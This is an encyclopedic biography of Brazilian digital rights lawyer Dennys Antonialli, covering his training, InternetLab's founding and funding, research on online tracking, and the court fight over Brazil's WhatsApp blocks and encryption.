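# Dennys Antonialli: Brazilian digital rights lawyer and co-founder of InternetLab

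## Legal training in Brazil, Germany and the United States, to 2014

Dennys Marcelo Antonialli is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in privacy, state surveillance and freedom of expression on the internet. In 2014 he co-founded InternetLab, a non-profit research centre in São Paulo that studies law, technology and human rights, and he later directed it. His career coincided with the years when Brazil wrote its basic internet law and its courts began to apply it. By 2019 he had testified before Congress and the Supreme Court, according to his speaker biography, *Dennys Antonialli* (2019), from RightsCon, a yearly conference on human rights and technology.

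### The Marco Civil da Internet

The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law of April 2014, sets rights for users and duties for companies that connect people to the internet or run applications such as websites, social networks and messaging services. Connection providers must treat all traffic alike (net neutrality) and keep a log of their customers' connections for a year. Companies that run applications must keep access logs for six months. Police and prosecutors need a court order to see either kind of log. As Congress passed it, the law made platforms liable for users' posts only if the platforms disobeyed a court order to remove them, with a few exceptions.

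The drafting was unusually open. In 2009 and 2010 the Ministry of Justice, with a team from the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), published a set of principles online, then a draft text, and invited anyone to comment. The biographical article *Ronaldo Lemos* credits Lemos, a lawyer, as the law's creator and leading advocate, which is generous given how many people contributed to the text. The government sent the bill to Congress in 2011, where it stalled, largely because telephone companies opposed net neutrality.

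Events abroad got the Marco Civil bill moving. In June 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the mass surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency. That September President Dilma Rousseff opened the UN General Assembly with a call for a multilateral "marco civil" for the governance and use of the internet. Antonialli discusses the speech in his doctoral thesis, *A arquitetura da Internet e o desafio da tutela do direito* (2017). Brazil's own Congress had not yet passed the bill when Rousseff spoke, but did so the following spring.

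Brazil still lacked a general law on personal data. The Marco Civil protected privacy in broad terms and required the authorities to get a court order for some kinds of user records, but it did not specify in detail what data a company could collect, for what purpose, or what a person could do about misuse. Three years after the law passed, Antonialli and Brito Cruz (2017), in *Privacidade e internet*, an essay for a Brazilian foundation, wrote that the country still had no complete framework for personal data. They thought this left Brazilians badly exposed, without effective remedies against those who violated their privacy. They also warned that the court-order rule would protect people only if judges applied it strictly. Congress passed a general data protection law, known as the LGPD, in 2018.

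A Brazilian lawyer who wanted to see how established data protection rules worked in practice therefore had to look mainly to Europe, and to the United States for the rival approach. Antonialli studied in both places, although nothing in his biographies links his first foreign degree to privacy.

### Three degrees

Antonialli earned his first law degree at the University of São Paulo (USP) in 2008. English-language biographies call it an LL.B. In Brazil, law is a five-year undergraduate course, and the degree is the usual route to the bar examination.

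The Master of Law and Business followed in 2010, awarded jointly by Bucerius Law School, a private law school in Hamburg, and WHU – Otto Beisheim School of Management. The one-year programme, taught in English, brings together lawyers and graduates of business and other subjects and teaches them company law, finance and management. It prepares people for commercial practice more than for research.

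Antonialli completed a Master of the Science of Law (J.S.M.) at Stanford Law School in 2011. The J.S.M. is a research degree, whereas most foreign lawyers who spend a year at an American law school take an LL.M., which consists mostly of courses. He took it through the Stanford Program in International Legal Studies (SPILS), which trains a small group of lawyers from abroad in social science methods and has each of them write a thesis based on original research. His teacher there was Lawrence Friedman, a historian of American law and a leading figure in the "law and society" tradition, which studies what law does in practice as well as what it prescribes. Antonialli later thanked Friedman for "transformative" guidance during the programme.

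The dates of these degrees are about as reliable as self-reported dates can be. They match in three profiles: HIIG's *Dennys Antonialli*, from the Berlin institute where he later held a fellowship; FAPESP's *Dennys Marcelo Antonialli*, from the São Paulo state research agency; and Necessary and Proportionate's *Dennys Antonialli*, from the website of a campaign for limits on surveillance. But all three probably rely on Antonialli's own account, because they share whole phrases and FAPESP cites his CV on Lattes, the national database that Brazilian researchers fill in themselves.

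### Civil liberties work in California

The same biographies all place him on the technology and civil liberties team, in the policy department, of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, the regional affiliate of an organisation that litigates and lobbies for constitutional rights. HIIG writes that he "interned" there, while FAPESP and Necessary and Proportionate write that he "worked" there. The two are compatible, but "interned" is more exact. None of the biographies gives a date, though the location suggests he was there during his Stanford year or shortly after it.

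HIIG also lists first prize in the 2011 Steven M. Block Civil Liberties award. Only FAPESP's note lists his work as a legal consultant to the Timor Leste Legal Education Project, again without a date. Stanford Law School ran the project with the Asia Foundation, a development organisation. The project produced teaching materials on the law of Timor-Leste, a former Portuguese colony that became independent in 2002. Portuguese is one of the country's official languages and the main language of its legislation, so a Brazilian lawyer at Stanford would have been an obvious choice.

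### The study of online tracking

In 2012 the *Stanford Journal of Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* published Antonialli's article "Watch your virtual steps", an empirical study of online tracking technologies under different regulatory regimes. Its practical question is whether companies track people differently where privacy laws differ. The article probably grew out of his SPILS research, given its date, journal and empirical approach.

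The technology at issue is mostly the cookie, which Antonialli and Brito Cruz describe as a small file that passes between a website's server and the visitor's device and lets the server recognise that device on a later visit. Without cookies, an online shop could not keep goods in a basket. But advertising companies also place their own "third-party cookies" through many unrelated sites, and can then combine one person's visits to a newspaper, a pharmacy and a travel agent into a profile. These profiles are worth money because advertisers bid to show advertisements to particular groups of users, in automated auctions that a chain of intermediaries runs in the background.

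The usual contrast in privacy regulation is between the United States and the European Union. According to Antonialli and Brito Cruz, American federal law covers personal data sector by sector, with separate rules for financial records, health records, children under thirteen and video rentals. Outside those sectors, companies largely write their own policies, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive ones. The European model treats privacy as a fundamental right, limits the collection and use of personal data across all sectors, and assigns enforcement to a dedicated public authority.

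Antonialli's article also deals with attitudes to privacy outside the law. He cites it in his thesis when describing how people responded to Google Street View, which publishes street-level photographs, as Google began to expand the service beyond the United States in 2008. Many people in Japan resisted the publication of pictures of the pavement outside their homes, which they considered private space. In the article he discusses a link between this resistance and what is often called Japan's "culture of shame". Czechs and Swiss had reservations about images of their houses and cars. Brazilians, he adds in the thesis, celebrated the service's arrival. He concludes that ideas of privacy depend on social, political and cultural values, which national laws reflect.

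If that is right, the question about tracking is harder to answer. If sites in one country carry fewer trackers than sites in another, the cause may be a stricter law, the public attitude that produced that law, or a smaller advertising industry.

For *Variations in Tracking in Relation to Geographic Location* (2015), Fruchter, Miao and colleagues rented servers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. They used an automated browser on each server to visit that country's 250 most popular sites, all at the same time, and counted the third-party cookies and each page's requests to outside domains. They then ranked all the sites together, giving higher ranks to those with more outside requests. The average rank was 575 for the United States, 512 for Australia, 493 for Germany and 407 for Japan. The American lead was statistically significant, but the gap between Germany and Australia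 was not. The United States also had the most third-party cookies.

Japan does not fit the idea that comprehensive law restrains tracking, although the results described so far do. Fruchter and colleagues class Japan with the United States as a country that regulates privacy sector by sector, yet it had the fewest outside requests of the four countries, well below Germany. They also found signs that a website's home country mattered more than the visitor's location, and they allowed that culture, business and politics might explain part of the pattern. They thought that earlier measurement studies had generally not examined the effect of national policy, and that the closest was a study of whether companies complied with a transatlantic privacy agreement. Antonialli's article comparing regulatory regimes had by then been in print for three years.

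More recent evidence is more favorable to the law. *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, a 2026 study, compared visits to the same 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and found 50.5% fewer tracker connections, on average, from inside the European Union than from outside it. Because the sites were the same, differences in reading habits between countries cannot explain the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had come into force in the meantime, in 2018. Enforcement seems to matter as much as the text of the law. In *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, a news report on the study, Help Net Security wrote that most of the reduction was in places where regulators bring cases. Brazil was one of the ten countries and was in the group with more tracking, although it had the LGPD by then. In *Privacy and Regulation*, Xavier and Bevilacqua (2023) had already found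 that most of the web pages they examined in Brazil were not transparent enough under that law.

### Doctoral research, NDIS, Berlin and Oxford

Antonialli returned to USP for a doctorate in constitutional law under Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a scholar of fundamental rights. He writes in his thesis acknowledgements that the project took five years, so it began in about 2012. He says that during those years he also founded and coordinated the Law, Internet and Society Nucleus (NDIS) at USP's law school, under Silva's supervision.

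NDIS was a "culture and extension" activity, the Brazilian term for university work that goes beyond the degree courses and is partly meant to reach the public. Undergraduates took part, and Antonialli says their opinions helped him develop his view of the field. He founded the group with Francisco Brito Cruz, his later co-author, who had finished his law degree at USP in 2011. Antonialli is described as a "founding member" in RightsCon's biography and as "coordinator" in the three older ones, and the thesis supports both descriptions.

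Both founders had an early interest in the Marco Civil. Antonialli won the "Brazilian Internet Framework Paper Contest", organised by Google and FGV's São Paulo law school, according to HIIG. Brito Cruz won an award from the same two organisers for work on the "Internet Framework Bill", according to his speaker's biography from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. These seem to be two English names for the same competition, and the word "bill" suggests that it took place before the law passed. Brito Cruz later wrote a master's dissertation at USP, dated 2015, about the drafting of the law.

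In 2013 Antonialli did research in Berlin at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), one of two research stays abroad during his doctorate. The year comes from RightsCon. His title varies by source: "fellow researcher" in RightsCon's and FAPESP's notes, "research fellow" in Necessary and Proportionate's, and "associated researcher" on the institute's current page, which lists him under a project on internet-based innovation. The institute's wording is the best guide to his formal status. Within the project he studied data protection and innovation, a subject that drew on both his business degree and his work on privacy. FAPESP's note describes him as still in Berlin a few lines after it mentions a teaching post from 2017 and 2018, so it was evidently only partly updated.

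RightsCon's biography is also the only source for the last item in his training, the Oxford Internet Institute's summer doctoral programme, which he attended in July 2014. The programme brings together doctoral students who study the internet, from many universities and disciplines, to discuss their research with each other and the institute's staff. He was still some years from completing his thesis. In the meantime he had taken on a second organisation. The biography from Necessary and Proportionate describes him as simultaneously a doctoral candidate, coordinator of NDIS and executive director of InternetLab.

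## Founding and directing InternetLab, from 2014

Antonialli founded InternetLab with Francisco Brito Cruz and Mariana Valente, from the same circle at USP that produced NDIS. The fullest explanation of why they set it up is a letter all three signed in the 2016–2017 yearbook of InternetLab (2017). They wrote it three years after founding the centre, in a publication that also presented the centre to funders and partners, so they naturally described the decision favourably. The letter shows what the three agreed on, but is only indirect evidence of what Antonialli himself thought.

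### A centre outside the university

The directors wrote that, as researchers at USP, they knew research could help change society, but the university's bureaucracy kept them from using it effectively to influence policy. They needed more money and autonomy than they had there. They gave no examples of the bureaucratic obstacles, but Brazilian public universities hire permanent staff through formal competitions and pass outside grants through their own administration, which would have been slow for a small group that wanted to respond to bills and court cases as they came up.

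InternetLab was founded in the same year as the Marco Civil, which Rousseff signed in April 2014 at the opening of NetMundial, a conference in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and activists discussed how to govern the internet. Internet users had passed half of Brazil's population a few years earlier. The directors thought these milestones had drawn the attention of the courts, Congress and the executive. The new law also left judges to decide what its general terms required, with little precedent.

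The directors thought Brazilian legal scholarship was poorly suited to this work. They called it "forense e manualesca", which the yearbook's English version translates as "forensic and manual". They seem to have meant research written to win lawsuits or fill textbooks. Few lawyers, they added, understood the technology, which made the policy debate arid. They also feared that Brazil's inequalities and violations of civil liberties would reappear online, and they wanted human rights advocates of different backgrounds to take part.

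American scholarship probably influenced the complaint about legal research. Antonialli had trained in the law and society tradition under Friedman at Stanford. Brito Cruz was a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Center for the Study of Law and Society in 2013, according to WAN-IFRA. Lawyers with that background could be expected to start a centre that surveys court rulings and does fieldwork.

Valente later gave a similar account of the founding in *Social Justice Leaders on What Matters* (2021), a filmed conversation with a Ford Foundation executive, published by the foundation. She said the founders believed that fundamental rights should guide technology policy, and that policymakers therefore needed evidence of how digital technologies affected those rights.

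### The co-founders

Brito Cruz, Antonialli's partner in NDIS, later earned a doctorate at USP. He specialises in platform regulation and election integrity, and in 2020 he published *Novo jogo, velhas regras* ("New game, old rules"), a book about law in a time of fake news. According to his biography in the Skoll Foundation's *Skoll World Forum Interviews* (2024), he coordinated NDIS from 2012 to 2014 and again from 2016 to 2019.

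Valente qualified as a data-processing technician before she studied law at USP, according to her staff page at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. She was legal coordinator of São Paulo's Museum of Modern Art until 2012, then spent two years at FGV's technology centre in Rio de Janeiro. Her subjects include copyright, hate speech and gender inequality. She told the Ford Foundation that gender and technology had been central to InternetLab from the beginning.

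She also coordinated NDIS from 2014 to 2016, so one or another of the founders ran the USP group for most of InternetLab's early years. Although the founders had moved their advocacy out of the university, they kept much of their teaching there, and InternetLab offered the NDIS course jointly with the law school.

### Research as a way to influence policy

In their letter "Why is Research our Advocacy Strategy?", the directors explained that they wanted to mediate between the state, companies and civil society. Nobody has to listen to a mediator, so they first needed legitimacy. They reasoned that their academic credentials would gain them access, but that they would keep it only if their research was relevant and impartial.

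InternetLab's stated mission is to help build solutions that protect human rights and promote democracy and social justice, so it has a goal before a project begins. This is in some tension with what Brito Cruz told the reporter Lissa Harris (2024) in *Interview with Francisco Brito Cruz (InternetLab)*, that a think tank does not have its answers before it asks its questions. But the centre can be committed to a value and still not know, for instance, whether a new technology serves or harms that value.

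InternetLab's work with judges and prosecutors was largely teaching. It gave a course on the technical and legal basics of the internet at the training school for federal prosecutors, and the 30 participants rated it 9.4 overall. In October 2017 it gave a lecture at São Paulo's school for judges on the structure of the internet and the right to privacy. Antonialli was probably the speaker, since the lecture's title closely resembles that of his thesis. He had spoken that June at the Supreme Court's hearing on the blocking of WhatsApp.

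In Congress, InternetLab's researchers appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime and before special committees on personal data and the sharing economy. The directors counted more than ten public hearings there in the first three years.

InternetLab used most of these channels for its work on "revenge porn", the sharing of intimate images without consent. In 2016, after long fieldwork with local collectives, it published *O corpo é o código* ("The body is the code"), a book on legal responses to the problem. Some of the collectives spoke at the launch. Students from NDIS wrote a technical note on a bill about revenge porn, and in December 2016 Tia Eron, the congresswoman in charge of reporting on the bill, met with them and InternetLab's team. Valente told the Ford Foundation that InternetLab was later "able to influence legislation" on the subject. That is her own assessment,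 but the note and the meeting make it credible that legislators at least knew the research.

InternetLab tried to influence companies as well as get information from them. Much of what people can do online depends on product design and terms of use, and the directors argued that the state is not the only policymaker. In November 2016 InternetLab brought Facebook together with leaders of social movements to discuss the platform's rules on free expression and violence. It also held a closed meeting on police and prosecutors' requests for user data, where company representatives met Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford Law School.

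It is hard to tell what such meetings achieved. Brito Cruz told the Skoll Foundation that platforms never confirm that they have changed something at a group's request, because they fear that more demands will follow. He told Harris that many of InternetLab's strategies for dealing with companies had failed, sometimes because the department it was talking to did not share its aims or only wanted publicity, and that "we were naive" about this. He did not say which projects he meant or when they took place.

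The community work was much smaller in scale. InternetLab's staff talked about online safety with 40 people aged 8 to 65 at a family welfare service, and ran a workshop for 50 pupils, parents and teachers in Jabaquara, a district of São Paulo. They had lunch with a women's collective in Grajaú, in the south of the city, and discussed how to report online violence. They also joined a discussion in nearby Parelheiros with children and teenagers about "Top 10" lists, which exposed young people online. The directors also wanted problems raised in the neighbourhoods to shape the research.

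From April 2016 to October 2017, InternetLab counted more than 80 events in over ten countries and more than 140 press citations, media appearances and opinion articles. It also produced academic publications, research reports and technical contributions to the Chamber of Deputies and the Supreme Court, between 4 and 14 of each. In their letter, the directors counted more than 200 press citations alone since 2014.

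These are InternetLab's own figures, and they measure how busy and visible it was. By 2024 it had largely stopped measuring success by press coverage because, as Brito Cruz told Harris, coverage shows only that an organisation "got a little bit of attention". He preferred to count citations in hearings and by the courts, but the yearbook gives no figures for these.

### The column "Deu nos autos"

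InternetLab reached general readers most regularly through "Deu nos autos", a column on the website of the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*, run in partnership with the paper's technology section, Link. The name means roughly "it was in the case file", a play on a common phrase for "it was in the paper", and the subtitle translates as "the internet in the dock". Antonialli, Brito Cruz and Valente wrote the column together, explaining what recent court decisions meant for internet users.

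In a 2015 review for the consumer institute Idec, *A internet, as decisões judiciais e você*, the lawyer Veridiana Alimonti listed some of the questions the column had taken up that year. They included whether a hotel can sue a guest over a bad online review or have it deleted, whether a judge may take into account something he has found on the internet outside the case, and whether there was a legal basis for an order to suspend WhatsApp in Brazil. Alimonti liked that the column avoided jargon and the expert's swagger, and thought it useful because nobody could yet be sure how courts would combine the Marco Civil with older rules. She was a sympathetic reader who belonged to Intervozes, a media rights group that moved in the same circles as InternetLab and later invited it to an event on free expression.

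Alimonti said the column had a new post every Tuesday. By October 2017 InternetLab counted more than 70 posts over three years, or about one a fortnight, so the column cannot have kept to that schedule throughout. InternetLab put the audience at more than 500,000 people but did not explain how it had measured this. Even a much smaller audience would be large for commentary on court rulings.

### Stanford and the classroom at USP

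In 2016 Antonialli returned to Stanford Law School as a visiting scholar at Friedman's invitation, according to his 2019 RightsCon biography. The biography doesn't give the length or subject of his stay, but he had not finished his thesis, so he probably worked on that.

RightsCon and FAPESP both say he was a professor in the Department of Public Law at USP's law school in 2017 and 2018. InternetLab says he taught constitutional law. The short span suggests the appointment was temporary, though neither biography gives the type of contract.

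The post fitted the centre's strategy, as the directors wrote that they planned to influence policy partly by training future lawyers and researchers. Besides the NDIS course, they offered one on technology and regulation at Insper, a private university in São Paulo. The students who wrote the technical note for Tia Eron were practising the kind of policy work that the directors had found hard to organise within USP.

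### The organisation he led

InternetLab's highest body is a general assembly of its members. Every three years the assembly elects a board of three directors, one of whom is the executive director. It also elects an audit committee of non-members, which approves the accounts. The directors appoint an advisory board, which in 2017 had five members, including the USP law professors Diogo Coutinho and José Eduardo Faria.

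Formally, Antonialli was first among three elected directors and answered to the members, but in 2017 the three directors were the three founders. The small staff consisted of four heads of research, three researchers and three interns, with an office on the Praça da República in central São Paulo. By 2024 InternetLab had 20 people in all.

| Research area | Head in 2017 | Example of its work in 2016–2017 |
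|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Surveillance | Jacqueline Abreu | Yearly report on state surveillance of communications |
| Inequalities and Identities | Natália Néris | Study of how domestic workers in São Paulo use the internet |
| Freedom of Expression | Thiago Oliva | Survey of court rulings on humorous content online |
| Information and Politics | None listed | Two-week course for 20 Latin American journalists |
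| Policy Watch | Beatriz Kira | Weekly bulletin on internet policy |

Policy Watch followed bills, court cases and government decisions across the whole field. The centre wanted to be useful before questions were decided, so this tracking was probably as important as any single study.

### Money and independence

InternetLab listed seven funders in its 2016–2017 yearbook. Four were non-profit organisations: the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Global Partners Digital and an unnamed foundation. Two were businesses: Google Brasil and the large corporate law firm Pinheiro Neto Advogados. The last was an anonymous individual.

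The 2016 funding chart shows shares of 71%, 28% and 1%, which almost certainly stand for foundations and other non-profits, companies, and individuals, in that order. The yearbook lists only one individual donor, and the clearly labelled 2020 chart shows a similar share for foundations and non-profits, 70.5%. If this reading is right, companies gave more than a quarter of the money. The yearbook does not give the sums, so it is impossible to say how much of this came from Google.

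InternetLab accepted funding only if it remained independent in designing and carrying out its projects, and free to publish any analysis or take any institutional position. It declined to act as a consultancy or law firm, and sold services only if they fitted its research mission.

These conditions protect what the centre writes after accepting money, but do not restrict whose money it accepts. They can do little about its choice of subjects, since a centre can avoid a topic that would annoy a funder without being asked. Outsiders also cannot check for conflicts of interest involving a funder whose name they do not know.

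InternetLab adopted stricter written rules on funding in 2020. Its English-language annual report (InternetLab, 2022) describes a new policy that bans funding tied to partisan activity and funding that could reasonably be seen as favouring private interests over the public interest. The policy also requires an advance review of large projects, in which the audit committee must take part. InternetLab adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in the same year. Companies supplied 19.7% of its funds in 2020, and development agencies supplied 9.8%.

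There is some evidence that company funding did not deter InternetLab from awkward subjects. Google was among its funders in 2020, yet InternetLab's *Relatório Anual 2020* (2021) lists among that year's publications a study of how a moderation tool from Jigsaw, part of the same corporate group as Google, treated the speech of drag queens. The results reflected badly on the tool. According to InternetLab, by 2025 Google, Meta and TikTok were former funders, and its institutional funding came from the Ford Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. WhatsApp still funded projects.

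InternetLab's independence is harder to judge when it and the companies want the same thing. Brito Cruz told the Skoll Foundation that InternetLab often takes companies' side when a government presses them to hand over user data without a court order. That position follows from its commitment to privacy and would also suit a corporate donor. The timing makes the best-known case easier to judge. When Antonialli addressed the Supreme Court in 2017 about the blocking of WhatsApp, neither WhatsApp nor its owner, Facebook, was among InternetLab's listed funders, though both were by 2020.

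## State surveillance, encryption and the WhatsApp blocks

The WhatsApp case was partly about whether a Brazilian court can make a foreign internet company obey it. Antonialli had examined a version of that question in his doctoral thesis at USP, whose title translates as "The architecture of the internet and the challenge for national states of protecting the right to privacy". The thesis is dated 2017 on its title page and 2016 in its abstract. The later date is better because he was still checking web sources in January 2017.

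### American companies and foreign privacy law

Antonialli started from the problem that advertising companies use the same tracking tools everywhere, while each country's privacy law mostly applies only within its borders. This mattered less when most conduct took place within one territory, because a state could usually enforce its law against whoever broke it. Online, a company in California can collect data on people in Brazil without opening an office there. He asked whether the American legal system offers any way to hold such a company to foreign rules, and what happens to those rules if it does not.

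One possible remedy Antonialli considered was the Safe Harbor agreement, which let American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck the agreement down in 2015, after a complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The US Federal Trade Commission was supposed to enforce the companies' promises, and Antonialli examined 39 of its Safe Harbor cases. He concluded that the commission was a poor enforcer of other countries' laws because its powers were limited and it paid attention to American commercial and political interests.

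The remaining option is the courts, but a Brazilian judgment has no force in the United States until an American court recognises it. Antonialli found that courts in California could refuse to recognise a foreign order about personal data if it imposed a fine, if it conflicted with local public policy, or if they thought the foreign court lacked jurisdiction. Article 11 of the Marco Civil applies Brazilian law to foreign companies that serve the Brazilian public, but an order against a company with no presence in Brazil still has to be recognised abroad.

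To see how many companies were in that position, he looked at the 80 most popular apps in Brazil on 1 October 2016 in each of the two main app stores. About half came from companies based in the United States. Companies with no commercial representation in Brazil made 67% of the apps in Google's store, compared with 45% in Apple's.

These figures depend on how the companies described themselves in their terms of use, privacy policies and public announcements. WhatsApp therefore counted as absent from Brazil, although its owner, Facebook, had a subsidiary there. Brazilian judges rejected that description when they sent orders for WhatsApp data to the subsidiary. If a court can treat the companies in one group as a single business, the survey overstates how many companies were beyond the reach of Brazilian courts.

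Antonialli concluded that American levels of protection spread abroad with American products, and he warned of "new forms of imperialism". He expected little from UN resolutions on digital privacy, which he thought companies could treat as good advice and ignore. He was probably too pessimistic about large markets, since the lower level of tracking measured inside the EU in 2026 suggests that active regulators can change how global sites behave.

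Antonialli wrote that states turn to application blocking when other remedies fail. Blocking appeals to them because a judge who cannot enforce an order against a company in California can still give orders to the local telephone company. He called blocks radical and compared them to artificial borders, but he took states' frustration seriously. He thought blocks might multiply as long as states could not effectively hold foreign companies responsible. He also accused internet companies of using doubts about jurisdiction as a shield.

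### Reports, ratings and a record of blocks

The thesis mostly left out police access to data held abroad. Antonialli worked on that subject at InternetLab with Jacqueline de Souza Abreu, who headed its research on privacy and surveillance. They wrote a report on state surveillance of communications in Brazil, explaining what data the authorities could obtain, under which laws and with what safeguards. They also edited the first volume of *Direitos fundamentais e processo penal na era digital* ("Fundamental rights and criminal procedure in the digital age").

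InternetLab's yearly rating "Quem defende seus dados?" ("Who defends your data?") compares how Brazilian internet providers protect their customers' data, including from the state. It follows a model from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Its criteria include whether a provider explains when it gives data to the police, challenges abusive requests in court, and tells customers about requests for their data. The rating can cover only published policies and known conduct, so a provider could score well and still cooperate too readily in private.

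The website bloqueios.info, also from InternetLab, collects Brazilian court orders to block whole apps or websites. It includes orders to connection providers, app stores and domain registrars, but not orders against only part of a site. InternetLab's *Contribuição por escrito* (2017), a written submission to the Supreme Court (STF), lists twelve orders from January 2007 to October 2016, eight of them from the last two years. In his thesis, Antonialli gave the total as eleven, with seven from those two years, so the team had probably added one since.

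Seven of the twelve orders punished a company for disobeying a court: four concerned WhatsApp, two Facebook and one YouTube. In the other five, judges thought the service itself was illegal. These targeted Tubby, Secret (an app for anonymous posts), Uber, a site that sold personal data and a group of three film sites. Higher courts overturned at least nine of the twelve orders, including all seven punitive ones and those against Uber and Secret. InternetLab could find only decisions open to the public, so the true number of orders may be higher.

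### Why judges blocked WhatsApp

All four WhatsApp orders arose from criminal investigations in which the company had not provided court-ordered access to suspects' communications.

| Block | Court | Main obstacle to access | Why a higher court lifted the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Teresina, Piauí | Jurisdiction | Disproportionate |
| December 2015 | São Bernardo do Campo, São Paulo | Jurisdiction | Disproportionate |
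| May 2016 | Lagarto, Sergipe | Jurisdiction and encryption | Disproportionate; questionable under the Marco Civil |
| July 2016 | Duque de Caxias, Rio de Janeiro | Encryption | Disproportionate; apparently contrary to the Marco Civil and freedom of communication |

WhatsApp Inc. had no office in Brazil, so judges sent their orders to Facebook's Brazilian subsidiary, which replied that it was a separate company and did not control WhatsApp. Judges answered that the two companies belonged to the same group, that the crimes and suspects were Brazilian, and that a company offering a service in Brazil must obey Brazilian courts. They would not go through Brazil's legal assistance treaty with the United States. But American law generally forbids providers to give the authorities the content of messages without an American warrant, so obeying a Brazilian order could mean breaking American law.

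The other obstacle was end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. WhatsApp announced in April 2016 that it had put this in place, so it was not the main issue in the first two cases. According to InternetLab, the company also did not keep delivered messages on its servers. It could supply account details and metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, but not the text of messages.

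The Lagarto judge, Marcel Maia Montalvão, did not believe this. Justice Edson Fachin reproduces his reasoning at length in an opinion in the STF case *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403*. Montalvão's case involved an interstate drug trafficking group, and the Federal Police had asked for a 72-hour suspension of WhatsApp. He conceded that a block would not collect any evidence and would stop the messages the police wanted to read. Its purpose was to force the company to respect Brazilian law. He had already ordered the arrest of Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, and he accused the company of mocking the courts and using millions of its users as a shield. He wrote that no fundamental right is absolute and that the public interest in stopping organised crime could limit privacy.

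The police also said they had never asked for old messages, only for a live copy of new ones, as in an ordinary telephone tap. They thought copying must be possible because users could view WhatsApp conversations on a computer through WhatsApp Web or send them by email. They found it unreasonable that a company could build a system and then be unable to control it, and pointed out that BlackBerry had passed on suspects' encrypted conversations.

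These examples prove less than the police thought. WhatsApp Web worked because the user linked a computer to their own phone, which could already decrypt the messages, so it did not show that the company could read them. The argument about the system's creator is better, because a company that writes an app can also rewrite it. But the police would then be demanding that WhatsApp redesign the service for everyone so that they can listen to a few people, rather than hand over something it already has. The judge in Duque de Caxias, Daniela Barbosa Assumpção de Souza, came close to saying so when she ordered the company to disable the encryption key.

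The harm from a block was much easier to show. In his thesis, Antonialli cited Abreu's estimate that the WhatsApp blocks had affected more than 100 million people, about half of Brazil's population, and Ronaldo Lemos's estimate that they had cost the economy more than R$360 million. Higher courts lifted the blocking orders within hours but did not settle whether WhatsApp had to obey the original orders for data.

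### Two cases and a public hearing

Two political parties took the dispute to the STF. In ADPF 403, a type of action against breaches of fundamental constitutional rules, the Partido Popular Socialista (later Cidadania) challenged the Lagarto decision. It asked the court to stop any judge from suspending WhatsApp again, arguing that blocks violate freedom of communication. In ADI 5527, a direct challenge to a statute, the Partido da República contested the parts of article 12 of the Marco Civil that allow a "temporary suspension" or "prohibition" of a company's activities. It also asked the court to restrict how judges interpret the rule on access to message content.

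InternetLab's *Public hearing on encryption and WhatsApp blockages* names Fachin as rapporteur of the first case and Justice Rosa Weber as rapporteur of the second. They held a joint hearing on 2 and 5 June 2017. The STF's *Decisão de convocação de audiência pública*, in which Fachin called the hearing, lists three outside groups already taking part in ADPF 403, including the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade, whose lawyer was Lemos. InternetLab was not among them, but a joint order published in April 2017 admitted it to the hearing.

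Antonialli spoke there for InternetLab. The written submission is a separate document, dated 22 May, eleven days before the hearing opened. He signed it as executive director, together with Brito Cruz and Abreu, and it drew heavily on Abreu's earlier work on the WhatsApp disputes. It is good evidence of a position he publicly endorsed, but not of what he emphasized at the hearing.

### InternetLab's case against the blocks

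In ADPF 403, InternetLab wrote that every block restricts freedom of communication but that some restrictions are constitutional, so it did not ask for a complete ban on blocking. In its view, a court could block an app or site if its main activity was illegal, no less restrictive measure would stop the violation, and the order had a legitimate purpose. A site devoted to child sexual abuse material would clearly meet these conditions.

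By this reasoning, the WhatsApp blocks failed every part of the test. The service was lawful, and blocking it would stop hundreds of millions of messages unrelated to any crime along with those of the suspects. Courts had other ways to put pressure on the company. The blocks were meant to punish disobedience, and InternetLab argued that the law did not expressly provide this penalty for it.

The claim that there were other ways is the weakest. InternetLab mentioned daily fines, which it said Brazil could enforce in foreign courts, and requests under the treaty with the United States. But in his thesis Antonialli had listed California's refusal to recognise foreign fines as one of the obstacles there, and WhatsApp was based in California. A Brazilian court could fine Facebook's local subsidiary instead, but only if it treated the subsidiary as responsible for WhatsApp, which was part of the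 dispute. InternetLab also admitted that treaty requests could take years and that the system no longer met the legitimate needs of the police.

A judge in a drug investigation therefore had some reason to think that neither alternative would work. But blocking did not work either, because the company could not hand over messages it was unable to read. Blocking also burdened people who had nothing to do with the case. These seem better arguments against blocking than the existence of good alternatives.

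The legal basis was also less clear than InternetLab's conclusion implied. On a narrow reading of article 12, a judge can suspend only a company's handling of data, and only if the company breaks the privacy and data protection rules in articles 10 and 11. On a broad reading, article 11 requires companies to respect Brazilian law in general, so refusing a court order for data also counts. And many apps cannot stop handling messages without stopping the service. InternetLab set out both readings fairly and added that judges might rely on their general procedural powers even if article 12 did not allow a suspension.

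Judges argued that encryption that makes interception impossible conflicts with the Constitution, which lets courts authorise interception in criminal investigations. InternetLab replied that Brazilian law did not prohibit strong encryption or require messaging companies to build in a way to intercept messages. The telecommunications regulator imposed such a duty on telephone companies, but not on internet applications. The two sides disagreed about whether the state's power to intercept communications obliges private companies to make interception possible. InternetLab had the stronger argument under existing law, since Congress had created no such duty, though this would not prevent Congress from creating one.

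It also opposed creating a special key for the police, arguing that the key would be a flaw in the system that criminals would inevitably find and use. It relied on *Keys under doormats*, a paper by leading computer security researchers. "Inevitably" is a strong word, but nobody had shown how to build a key that only an authorised official could use.

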